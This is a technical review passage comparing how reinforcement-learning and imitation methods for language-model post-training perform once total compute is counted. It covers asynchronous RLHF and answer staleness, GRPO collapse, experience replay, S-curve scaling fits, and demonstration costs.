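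*B* is the number of answers in a batch, and *K* is the number of workers. An answer takes *μ*_gen to generate and *μ*_train to train on, on average, and the longest answer takes *L*_gen to generate. Training uses each answer *E* times. The asynchrony ratio *α* is the largest staleness the system allows, measured in updates. The two bounds differ only in the term for the longest answer.

Suppose 64 workers generate 256 answers, which take 10 seconds each on average and 100 seconds at most, and training takes 5 seconds per answer. The shared term is 60 seconds, so the synchronous bound is 160 seconds. The asynchronous bound is 110 seconds with *α* = 1 and 93 seconds with *α* = 2, and it approaches 60 seconds as *α* grows. Allowing answers to be two updates old therefore achieves two thirds of the possible reduction in the bound.

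### How much staleness each method tolerates

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how stale answers affect the policy. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used theirs, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to measure how often the trained policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

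Each run made 256 updates on mini-batches of 512 answers, about 131,000 answers in total. To vary the staleness, the researchers had the policy generate between 1 and 64 mini-batches at a time and then made one update on each. With 64, the policy generated new answers only four times, and the last update of each round used answers 63 updates old. Every run used the same number of answers, so for any one method the comparison of fresh and stale answers is compute-matched.

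PPO did best with fresh answers. It did nearly as well with two mini-batches per round, but its win rate fell as the number of mini-batches rose. On a plot of win rate against drift from the starting model, all the PPO runs lay on roughly the same curve, but those with staler answers had not moved as far along it. More updates might therefore make up for the staleness, but they would use more FLOPs.

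Online DPO held up much better, and it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 mini-batches per round. One possible reason is that it samples two answers per prompt, while PPO samples one. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried Best-of-2, which samples two answers and trains on the better one. It also lost performance with stale answers, so they suspect that the DPO loss helps by contrasting a good answer with a bad one. Tang and colleagues had found almost the reverse when they shuffled the answers from an online run. Best-of-2 kept its performance, while IPO lost it. Shuffling also gives the policy answers from later versions of itself, which may explain the difference.

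Larger policies tolerated stale answers better. With a 410-million-parameter policy, online DPO fell well short of its best result at 16 and 32 mini-batches per round, but with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy it stayed close even at 64. A larger reward model reduced overoptimization but didn't make the policy more tolerant of stale answers.

### The reported speed-ups

These results suggested that answers one update old would do little harm. In the asynchronous summarization runs, one GPU generated answers while three trained on the previous batch with online DPO. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy reached the same quality about 25% faster than in synchronous training. But the synchronous run generated answers with a library designed for training, while the asynchronous run used vLLM, which is designed for generation and was 12 times as fast in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, so the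 25% doesn't isolate the effect of running generation and training in parallel.

Two larger experiments used vLLM in both versions. One used eight GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a general chatbot, and the other used four to train a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In each experiment, one GPU generated responses and the others trained the model. In the synchronous versions, the generating GPU and the training GPUs took turns working. Quality is the win rate against human-written answers for the chatbot and accuracy for GSM8K.

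| Run | Synchronous, minutes | Asynchronous, minutes | Increase in speed | Synchronous quality | Asynchronous quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO, main results | 230 | 142 | 62% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Chatbot, online DPO, appendix | 213 | 154 | 38% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Chatbot, PPO | 507 | 446 | 14% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 218 | 129 | 69% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The paper describes the chatbot run as about 40% faster and the GSM8K run as 68% faster, but it calculates the two figures differently. In the main results, the chatbot run took 38% less time, a 62% increase in speed, which is close to the GSM8K figure. The appendix timings give a smaller gain, and the measured time per update supports them. A synchronous update took 54 seconds (21 to generate and 33 to train), and an asynchronous update took 39 seconds.

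In each synchronous update, one GPU generated answers for 21 seconds, then the other seven trained for 33. The eight GPUs were therefore busy for 252 of the 432 available GPU-seconds and idle 42% of the time. Perfect overlap would have cut the update from 54 seconds to 33, but the parallel version took 39 because the two processes slowed each other down and had to exchange answers and weights.

A different synchronous design might have done better still. If all eight GPUs could generate together and then train together, with perfect scaling and no switching time, the 252 GPU-seconds would take 31.5 seconds. No real system reaches this, because switching takes time and memory, but it shows how much the speed-up depends on the baseline. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimized synchronous software would probably outperform their setup.

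Lu and colleagues measured the gain at a larger scale, training 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics with 16 to 128 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, asynchronous training processed answers up to 2.24 times as fast as an ordinary synchronous system with the same hardware. Synchronous training can achieve part of that gain without using stale answers. In one test, its generation time fell from 125 to 37 seconds per step when the system assigned each new answer to the next free worker and generated some spare answers to avoid waiting for the slowest. The spare answers add some FLOPs.

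With 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, allowing a staleness of one update raised throughput by 28% over synchronous training, and allowing two raised it by 64%. Higher limits brought no further gain. With limits of two and eight, accuracy stayed close to that of synchronous training, even with ordinary GRPO, although Lu and colleagues tested this only with small batches.

Measuring compute in time rather than FLOPs can change the ranking of methods as well as the size of the gaps. The synchronous chatbot run with PPO took 2.4 times as long as the one with online DPO, partly because PPO's critic took up memory and forced smaller batches. In forward units, with models of equal size, PPO would have used between 0.8 and 1.7 times as much compute as online DPO, depending on whether the 100,000 episodes in each run were prompts or answers. The two measures agree better on GSM8K, where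 RLOO trained on all four answers to each problem and online DPO trained on the best and the worst. RLOO took 1.8 times as long (385 minutes against 218) and used about 1.7 times the FLOPs.

### Using the idle side

Generation and training rarely take the same amount of time, so in an asynchronous run one group of GPUs usually still has to wait for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to use this idle time.

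If generation is slower than training, the training GPUs can make more updates on each mini-batch. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, making two or three updates instead of one raised the win rate for a given number of answers, but the policy drifted further from the starting model. The extra updates may take no extra time, but they use more FLOPs. If the software stores the reference model's probabilities, online DPO uses 12 forward units per prompt with one update, 18 with two and 24 with three.

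With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, training took twice as long as generation. The researchers therefore generated four answers per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and the worst. This doubled the average difference in reward within a pair, so they halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The run reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, though again with more drift. It also used fewer FLOPs, because using four answers raises compute from 12 units per prompt to 16, but halving the number of updates brings the total to two thirds of the original.

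### When GRPO collapses

The summarization runs lost quality gradually as their answers got older. With GRPO, stale answers can also make training fail outright. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO with no correction for staleness. They refreshed the generating copy every *s* updates. The table gives the number of updates before the reward suddenly dropped, which was the same for both models.

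| Updates between refreshes (*s*) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when *s* times the learning rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. This is because how far the policy has moved since it generated the answers matters more than the number of updates since then, and the distance it moves in each update depends on the learning rate.

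Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled the time. An unstable run with a low learning rate can therefore look healthy for hundreds of updates, and a short experiment may end before it collapses. The times in the table agree exactly partly because the researchers could record a collapse only at a refresh. They also ran most settings only once, though three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter runs with *s* = 32 gave the same times. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with *s* = 16 showed the same pattern but lasted twice as long before collapsing.

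Staleness therefore affects total FLOPs in a way that counting FLOPs per update doesn't show. Doubling *s* halves the highest safe learning rate. If the policy then needs twice as many updates to learn as much, the run uses twice the compute. There is little reason to accept this extra compute in a system that gets most of its speed-up from a staleness of one or two updates, as ROLL Flash did.

Other researchers try to make older answers safer to use. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the usual clipping limit as answers get older. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes updates made while an answer is being generated from those made while the finished answer waits for training. Its method discards answers that are too stale and reached its best result sooner than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training, although generating the discarded answers still used compute. Long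 answers take longer to generate and so tend to be staler, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes this effect in its simulations. Staleness also causes a problem for methods with a critic, because the critic learns to predict the rewards of an older policy. Zhao and colleagues correct for this and report stable training with answers 50 updates old.

### A loss designed for old answers

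Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replace GRPO's loss with one that doesn't assume fresh answers. Their method, OAPL, starts from the same equation for the reward as DPO. DPO cancels the term *β* log *Z*(*x*) by comparing two answers, while OAPL estimates it from a group of *G* answers:

$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_i\mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i) - \hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

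*π*_gen is the older copy of the policy that generated the answers, and it also serves as the reference model. Suppose *β* = 1 and one of four answers is correct, with a reward of 1, while the others have a reward of 0. Then *V̂* is 0.36, and the loss is lowest when the policy has raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.64 nats and lowered that of each wrong answer by 0.36 nats. This target stays the same however many updates the policy makes before the next refresh.

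On competition mathematics, OAPL with a refresh every 50 updates beat GRPO with answers at most one update old. OAPL's learning rate was 10⁻⁶, so the product of *s* and the learning rate was about 16 times the lowest value at which GRPO collapsed in Song and colleagues' experiments. The models and data differed, but this suggests that the limit they found on this product comes from GRPO's loss and wouldn't apply to every online method.

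For programming, Ritter and colleagues used an almost offline procedure. A 14-billion-parameter model generated eight answers to each training problem and trained on them for one pass, about 400 updates. The updated model then generated answers to 4,000 of the problems and trained on those for four passes. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO, while using about 200,000 generated answers compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. They chose the best of four checkpoints by scores on the benchmark itself, which favours their method somewhat.

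OAPL's saving in FLOPs is smaller than its saving in answers because it trained on some answers four times. DeepCoder's early answers were also shorter, which reduces its total to the equivalent of about 580,000 answers. If both rounds of OAPL used eight answers per problem and DeepCoder trained once on every answer, OAPL used a little under half as many FLOPs as DeepCoder.

### Replaying answers

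Most online methods discard an answer after one update. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) instead keep recent answers in a buffer and train on random draws from it, so that each answer contributes to several updates (*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO on eight GPUs. With five GPUs generating answers and three training, each answer was used about 3.4 times on average, and the run needed up to 40% less compute to reach a given accuracy than a run without a buffer.

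The buffer's 40% saving is in GPU-seconds, and it probably uses more FLOPs than training without it. The researchers estimated that generating a batch took 5.28 times as many GPU-seconds as training on it. By the usual count, generation takes only a third as many FLOPs as training, so each FLOP of generation took about 16 times as long. The buffer cut each update to 43% of its original GPU-seconds, so a total saving of 40% implies about 1.4 times as many updates. Counting a forward pass over one answer as one unit of FLOPs, and assuming no reference model, an update takes 4 units per answer when answers are fresh and about 3.3 when each answer is used 3.4 times. Multiplying 3.3 by 1.4 gives 4.6 units, about 15% more FLOPs than without the buffer.

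The theory in the same paper shows how the measure of compute can change the choice of method. It estimates the best number of uses per answer as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho + 1/x}}$$

where *μ* is the cost of generating an answer relative to training on it, *x* is the age at which answers leave the buffer, in updates, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly replayed answers repeat the same information. If *x* is 4 and *ρ* is 0.25, the formula gives 3.2 uses with *μ* = 5.28, but 0.8 with *μ* = 1/3. A team that pays for GPU time should then use each answer about three times, while a team that minimizes FLOPs shouldn't reuse answers at all.

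The saving in GPU time seems reliable. Arnal and colleagues ran the main comparison with ten random seeds. They also searched over learning rates and buffer sizes with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the best runs with a buffer consistently beat the best runs without one. Larger buffers made learning slower but more stable. Reusing each answer too many times eventually lowered accuracy, just as offline methods can overfit a fixed dataset.

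### What remains of offline training's advantage

In the chatbot experiment, offline DPO on existing pairs could have used all eight GPUs for training. With perfect scaling, an update would have taken about 29 seconds, compared with 54 for synchronous online DPO and 39 for asynchronous. Running generation in parallel reduced offline training's speed advantage per update from a factor of 1.9 to 1.35, and perfect overlap would have reduced it to 1.14. Online DPO still uses 1.5 times as many FLOPs (12 units against 8), before counting the training of the reward model. For chat answers of a few hundred tokens, most of offline training's time advantage over synchronous online DPO came from GPUs that the synchronous method left idle.

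Long reasoning is different because generation takes most of the GPU time, and running it in parallel with learning can't remove that time. Given the GPU times that Arnal and colleagues measured, an online update on fresh answers takes 6.3 times as many GPU-seconds as an offline update on existing ones. Replay lowers the ratio to about 3.8 once the extra updates are counted.

As with FLOPs, this advantage disappears if a team has to generate its own dataset and trains on it only once. Under the same assumptions, ten offline trials on one dataset take as much GPU time as about 15 rounds of training alone, compared with 63 for ten online runs and 38 for ten with replay. The almost-offline procedure of Ritter and colleagues keeps much of this benefit. The starting model generates the larger of the two sets of answers, so every trial can reuse that set. The researchers have also published both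 sets.

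## Studies that plot quality against total compute

Most of the comparisons so far give each method one score, at the end of training. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 instead plot each method's quality against total compute. They use mathematics and web tasks, with automatic checks instead of a learned reward model, so they don't test learning from human preferences. But they show how much the ranking of methods can depend on the compute budget and on which computation is counted in the total.

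### Why steps are a poor measure

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual way of training reasoning models, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with methods that mix imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage. One of these methods, LUFFY, trains on eight answers per problem, seven from the policy and one from a stronger model. Another, ReLIFT, periodically interrupts reinforcement learning to imitate solutions to problems that the policy can't solve.

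In the main comparison, every method ran 500 reinforcement-learning steps of 128 problems each, but answers averaged 2,200 tokens with LUFFY, 3,000 with ReLIFT and 4,200 with GRPO after fine-tuning. A step therefore took about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs with LUFFY, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ with ReLIFT and 2.4 × 10¹⁷ with GRPO. Over the same number of steps, the GRPO stage used 1.8 times as much compute as LUFFY, before counting the fine-tuning.

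The number of answers per problem can make comparisons by step count even more misleading. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary reinforcement learning on very hard problems, with 8 to 64 answers per problem. Accuracy plotted against steps was higher with more answers. But a step with 64 answers uses eight times as much compute as one with 8, and accuracy plotted against FLOPs still rose only slowly.

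Plotting quality against compute also shows where one method overtakes another. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B either to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or with various kinds of reinforcement learning. Within 25 exaFLOPs (25 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs), several of the reinforcement-learning methods reached an average of about 71.5 on a set of mathematics tests, while pure imitation reached 69.8. After that, the reinforcement-learning curves flattened. The researchers estimate that no amount of further training would take DAPO past 74.3 or LUFFY past 72.7. Imitation improved more slowly but peaked at 76.9.

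The curves therefore cross somewhere above 25 exaFLOPs. For a team that can use only one method, reinforcement learning is the better choice on a smaller compute budget and imitation on a much larger one. The crossing moves to a higher budget as the axis includes more of the compute DeepSeek-R1 uses to generate text.

### Ceiling and efficiency

To compare such curves, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit each one with an S-shaped formula:

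$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R_C* is the share of validation problems that the policy solves after *C* units of compute, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. *C*_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

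Suppose a policy starts at 0.3 and has a ceiling of 0.6. It reaches 0.45 at *C*_mid whatever the value of *B*. At three times that compute, it reaches 0.57 if *B* is 2 and 0.525 if *B* is 1. Khatri and colleagues treat *B* as the measure of efficiency, which works for long runs, but a larger *B* is a disadvantage below *C*_mid. At a third of *C*_mid, the policy reaches 0.33 if *B* is 2 and 0.375 if *B* is 1.

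The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each of 48 problems per update, and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. The axis shows compute in GPU-hours rather than FLOPs, which makes generation a much larger share of the total. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated answers and 16 trained the policy, so generation took 80% of the GPU-hours, although it accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOPs in a run without a reward model or a reference model.

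The compute axis leaves out the initial supervised fine-tuning on 32 billion tokens, which all the methods share. That step would take about 1,100 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, which is small compared with the 16,000 GPU-hours of a long test run.

#### PipelineRL

Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of running generation and training in parallel. In the more common one, the policy generates a large batch of answers and then trains on it for up to eight updates. In PipelineRL, the generating chips run continuously. After each update, the training chips send the new weights to the generating chips, which use them to continue their unfinished answers.

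PipelineRL had a clearly higher *B*, while *A* stayed almost the same. Both methods were approaching about the same accuracy, but PipelineRL got there with fewer GPU-hours. It would therefore look much better in a comparison at one small budget, but hardly different if both methods were trained for long enough.

Khatri and colleagues attribute the higher efficiency to less idle time, but that can't be the whole explanation if the formula holds exactly. Running every step in 30% less time would lower *C*_mid by 30% without changing *B*. A change in *B* suggests that the policy also learned differently from each step, which they explain in the appendix by the fact that PipelineRL's answers are fresher. If compute were measured in FLOPs, the saving in idle time would disappear and only the benefit of fresher answers would remain.

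The researchers also claim in the appendix that PipelineRL raises the ceiling, whereas in the main text they treat the two ceilings as similar. They estimated a margin of error of 0.02 for *A* from three repeated runs of the final recipe, so a small difference in ceiling would be hard to establish.

Changing the loss function also affected efficiency more than the ceiling. They report that *B* was 2.01 with a loss called CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss, while the ceilings were about equal. If the midpoints were also equal, DAPO's loss would need 16% more compute than CISPO to reach 90% of the possible gain and 36% more to reach 99%.

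#### Which ceiling, and for which recipe

In earlier experiments, with a less refined recipe, CISPO had raised the ceiling well above DAPO's. Similarly, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early recipe but made little difference in the final one. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a method with a low ceiling in one setup may not have a low ceiling in another.

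The final recipe, ScaleRL, gives good examples of changes that raise the ceiling and slow the policy down. The last column of the table follows from the fitted values and doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

| ScaleRL run | *C*_mid, GPU-hours | *B* | *A* | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 768 answers per update | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 8,000 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 40,000 |
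| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 36,000 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 16,000 |

Larger batches and longer answers each raised the ceiling by 0.035, which is more than the margin of error, but they made the policy about five times slower to approach it. If the policy started with an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted curves for the small and large batches cross between 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. A team that compared them at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the small batch, even though the large batch would do better in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

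The number of answers per problem (the group size) mattered less than batch size. When Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 and kept the total number of answers per update fixed, the ceilings stayed between 0.585 and 0.610. The earlier comparisons in which larger groups seemed to help also gave those groups more total compute.

The S-curve also closely predicted the second 50,000 GPU-hours of the researchers' longest run when they fitted it to the first 50,000. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the policy would eventually solve every problem, while the S-curve put the ceiling at 0.645, close to where the run levelled off.

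The forecasts assume that training stays stable. A recipe based on GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which a formula that only rises can't represent. The researchers also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting, which is longer than many published experiments, because early progress followed a different pattern.

### Paying for a teacher

Khatri and colleagues started all the methods from the same fine-tuned model. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the amount of supervised training, and its compute axis includes the compute used to produce the demonstrations.

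Vattikonda and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to do tasks on websites, such as filling in a form or choosing a date. The model first learned to imitate successful attempts by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It then practised on its own with GRPO, getting a reward when it completed a task. The researchers started GRPO from several points along the same imitation run, so each branch divided its compute differently between imitation and GRPO. Their compute totals include the larger model's failed attempts, which they threw away.

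Generating text with the teacher takes more compute per token than any other step. Each token from the 70-billion-parameter teacher takes as much compute as 8.75 forward passes of the student, and training the student on it takes another 3. On simpler web tasks, the teacher succeeds about 63% of the time. If failed attempts are as long as successful ones, counting them raises the compute for a demonstration from 11.75 passes per token to about 17. In GRPO, where the student generates its own attempts and trains on them, each token takes 4 passes.

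On MiniWoB++, a set of simpler tasks, pure imitation reached its best result after about 11 exaFLOPs. A run that switched to GRPO early matched that result after about 6 exaFLOPs, or 45% less compute. The table shows percentage success rates for the best runs of each kind. "New goals" means new versions of training tasks, and WorkArena is a harder set of office tasks.

| | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
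|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| GRPO only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Imitation only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

The two-stage student did about as well as its teacher on MiniWoB++. On new WorkArena tasks, it beat pure imitation by 2.4 points, but each score had a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GRPO alone did badly on WorkArena because the untrained student rarely succeeded, so it had little to learn from.

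The 45% saving is less certain than it looks, because the paper's formula adds the teacher's generation to every epoch of imitation. That is correct if the teacher produces new demonstrations for each epoch. If the student reuses the same demonstrations, the teacher generates them only once. Five epochs would then take about 24 passes per token instead of 59 (leaving out failed attempts), and the saving could disappear, because pure imitation uses the most compute on this stage.

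The absolute totals also appear to be three to four times too high, because the formula starts from a count that already includes the backward pass and then multiplies it by four for training. This inflates every stage by a similar factor, so it has little effect on the comparison.

The compute axis leaves out the search for good settings, for which Vattikonda and colleagues trained 1,370 configurations. If these averaged one exaFLOP each, the search used more than 200 times the compute of the 6-exaFLOP run. The best settings also changed with the amount of imitation. For example, training on tasks of medium difficulty helped a student that had seen no demonstrations but hurt one already trained by imitation. A comparison that used the same settings at every switching point would have favoured whichever point those settings suited.

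In a second set of experiments, the researchers replaced GRPO with filtering. After imitation, the student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained only on its own successful attempts. This was more stable than GRPO. The student's success rate on MiniWoB++ rose from 57.0% to 65.0% on new goals and from 56.5% to 61.5% on new tasks. As with the Llama student, the runs that switched early achieved more for the same compute. The experiments don't show whether filtering or GRPO is better, because they used different students.

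#### When to stop imitating

Vattikonda and colleagues recommend switching to reinforcement learning early, though not at the very start. Ding and colleagues recommend waiting until imitation has stopped improving the validation loss, or has even begun to overfit slightly. Vattikonda and colleagues were looking for efficiency, and an early switch got their web agent to a given success rate with less compute. Ding and colleagues wanted a higher ceiling, which is a larger *A* in the S-curve, and a late switch gave their mathematics model the highest one.

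The cost of demonstrations may also affect when to switch from imitation to GRPO. Switching early makes more sense when each demonstration costs four times as much as a practice attempt. When the demonstrations already exist, continuing to imitate them takes only 3 passes per token, compared with 4 for GRPO.

### Paying for rejected answers

Setlur and colleagues used no teacher in their main experiments. They selected 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on such problems because every answer in a group usually gets a reward of zero. The researchers therefore had the model keep trying until it had solved each one once.

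The obvious way to use these answers is to fine-tune the policy on them and then start reinforcement learning. This first step is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a very large *n*. Setlur and colleagues propose PrefixRL, which instead uses the answers as hints. It cuts off each correct answer at a random point between 40% and 80% of its length and adds the first part to the prompt. The policy writes the rest and trains only on what it wrote. Each problem has three such prompts, and the policy also trains on the original problems without hints.

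Sampling all those answers takes a large part of the compute. The paper counts it as 2*RND* FLOPs per problem, where *R* is the number of attempts, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens per attempt. If the model needs 512 attempts for each of the 1,000 problems, it generates 512,000 answers, at one forward pass each. A step of ordinary reinforcement learning generates 1,024 answers (eight for each of 128 problems) and trains on them, which takes as much compute as 4,096 forward passes if the answers are equally long. Ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore take 125 steps before PrefixRL took its first, and the main runs lasted only 400 steps.

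A plot against steps would start both methods at the same point and hide this delay. It would also hide that PrefixRL generates less than half as many tokens per step as ordinary reinforcement learning, because the hints supply the beginning of most answers.

When all compute is counted, PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the training problems as the strongest competing method, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with about half the compute. Its final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher for the Llama model and 30 points higher for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. These tests gave no hints, but they used problems the policy had trained on, so the results could partly reflect memorization. The improvement also carried over to new problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, where PrefixRL solved 12% more on the first attempt than the strongest fine-tuned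 alternative at equal compute.

Fine-tuning on the 1,000 correct answers seems to have done harm as well as good. It sharply reduced the entropy of the policy's answers, leaving reinforcement learning few alternatives to explore. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in RAFT++, which trained only on correct answers. A low ceiling for filtered fine-tuning may therefore come from how the policy uses the selected answers rather than from the answers themselves.

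The up-front compute depends on which model does the sampling. Sampling hints from Qwen for Llama took less compute and the hints worked equally well, while sampling them from Llama for Qwen took more and the hints helped less. A team that already has correct answers from earlier runs can leave this compute out, as with an offline preference dataset. The paper's title refers to this situation. The formula doesn't include the sampling used to identify the hard problems.

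### Two stages against mixed methods

Limozin and colleagues report fewer points than a full curve, but they include most of the numbers needed to check their comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They ran the two-stage method once with 500 steps of GRPO and once with only 50 steps at five times the learning rate, and they reproduced LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests in other subjects. The total compute for the 500-step run is estimated from the paper's own rates.

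| | FLOPs, × 10¹⁹ | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.43 | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then 50 steps of GRPO | 3.63 | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then 500 steps of GRPO | about 14.5 | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| LUFFY | 6.65 | 46.3% | 58.0% |
| ReLIFT | 8.76 | 48.8% | 56.2% |

The short two-stage run used a little over half as much compute as LUFFY and scored 9.3 points higher on mathematics. Fine-tuning alone also beat both mixed methods on mathematics, with less than 40% of the compute. LUFFY's developers reported 50.1%, which is higher than in the reproduction but still below the score for fine-tuning alone.

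The paper's 500-step run scored highest, but its 50-step run used the least compute. The longer run used about twice as much compute as LUFFY. Its extra steps took three times as many FLOPs as the entire 50-step run and added 1.4 points on mathematics, so the two-stage method was already close to its maximum accuracy after 50 steps.

These totals leave out the compute used to generate the demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 46,000 solutions of 4,200 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Adding this brings the short run to 5.1 × 10¹⁹ and LUFFY, which uses the same solutions, to 8.1 × 10¹⁹. ReLIFT might need fewer solutions, because it trained on fewer than 9,000. Even then, the short run would use more compute than ReLIFT only if DeepSeek-R1 had written more than four solutions for each one that the dataset kept. Counting DeepSeek-R1's compute therefore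 narrows the gap but probably doesn't change the order.

Earlier papers had found that mixed methods outperformed the two-stage method. Limozin and colleagues trace much of this advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When the software split a batch into parts to save memory, the optimizer received only the first part's gradients. A second bug, in another library, weighted the parts incorrectly. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of fine-tuning from 48.3% to 54.0% on a slightly different set of tests. Poor settings had a similar effect in another paper, where a learning rate ten times lower contributed to a loss of 5.5 points.

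No choice of axis would have revealed these problems. The faulty runs used as much compute as the correct ones, so a compute-matched plot would have shown a low curve for fine-tuning, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it. An independent implementation exposed the error.

The advantage of two stages was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which started with less mathematical knowledge. Fine-tuning alone scored 33.9%, and 500 steps of GRPO raised this to 43.7%, while the best of five mixed methods reached 21.5%. The mixed methods started with almost no correct answers, so most of their generated answers provided no training signal. After fine-tuning, the policy already received about 60% of the possible reward at its first GRPO step.

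The results don't rule out that mixed methods would catch up with more compute. Limozin and colleagues give FLOP totals only for the ends of the LUFFY and ReLIFT runs, and they didn't try a mixed method on an already fine-tuned policy. Ding and colleagues tried this with several mixed methods and found that fine-tuning followed by DAPO still did best.

### What changes with a learned reward model

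All five studies used rewards that took almost no compute and were nearly always correct, unlike the rewards from a model trained on preferences.

A reward model as large as the policy adds one forward pass for every generated answer, so it most affects methods that score many answers and train on few of them. In the comparison by Limozin and colleagues, this would raise the short two-stage run from 3.6 to 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, LUFFY from 6.7 to 8.0 and ReLIFT from 8.8 to 10.9, not counting the compute needed to train the reward model. The increase is smallest for the short run because it generates the fewest answers. For PrefixRL, scoring would double the compute used for initial sampling but add only a quarter to that of an ordinary training step. In the example with 512 attempts per problem, the delay before the first update would grow from 125 steps to 200.

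The S-curve can only rise, which is reasonable for accuracy on problems with known answers. But a learned reward model makes errors, and overoptimizing against it can make the true quality of the answers peak and then fall. An S-curve fitted to the reward model's scores would predict a ceiling for those scores and could miss the fall. Researchers would need a separate judge to measure quality for the vertical axis, and they couldn't safely forecast the second half of a run from the first. The ceiling would also depend on the reward model's size and training data, so using more compute on the reward model would be another way to raise it.

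The case for extensive imitation before reinforcement learning may be weaker in preference optimization. On WorkArena and in the Llama experiments by Limozin and colleagues, imitation helped partly because the untrained policy rarely earned a reward. A learned reward model scores every answer, and two answers to the same prompt rarely get identical scores, so the policy usually has a signal to learn from. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that supervised training beforehand helped both DPO and PPO on programming problems, and most preference tuning already starts from a fine-tuned model.

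For learned preferences, the compute axis should count the same work, including generating a teacher's answers and any answers that are rejected. Larger batches can look worse at 16,000 GPU-hours and better at 100,000, so comparing DPO and PPO at a single budget can't show which would reach higher quality with enough compute.

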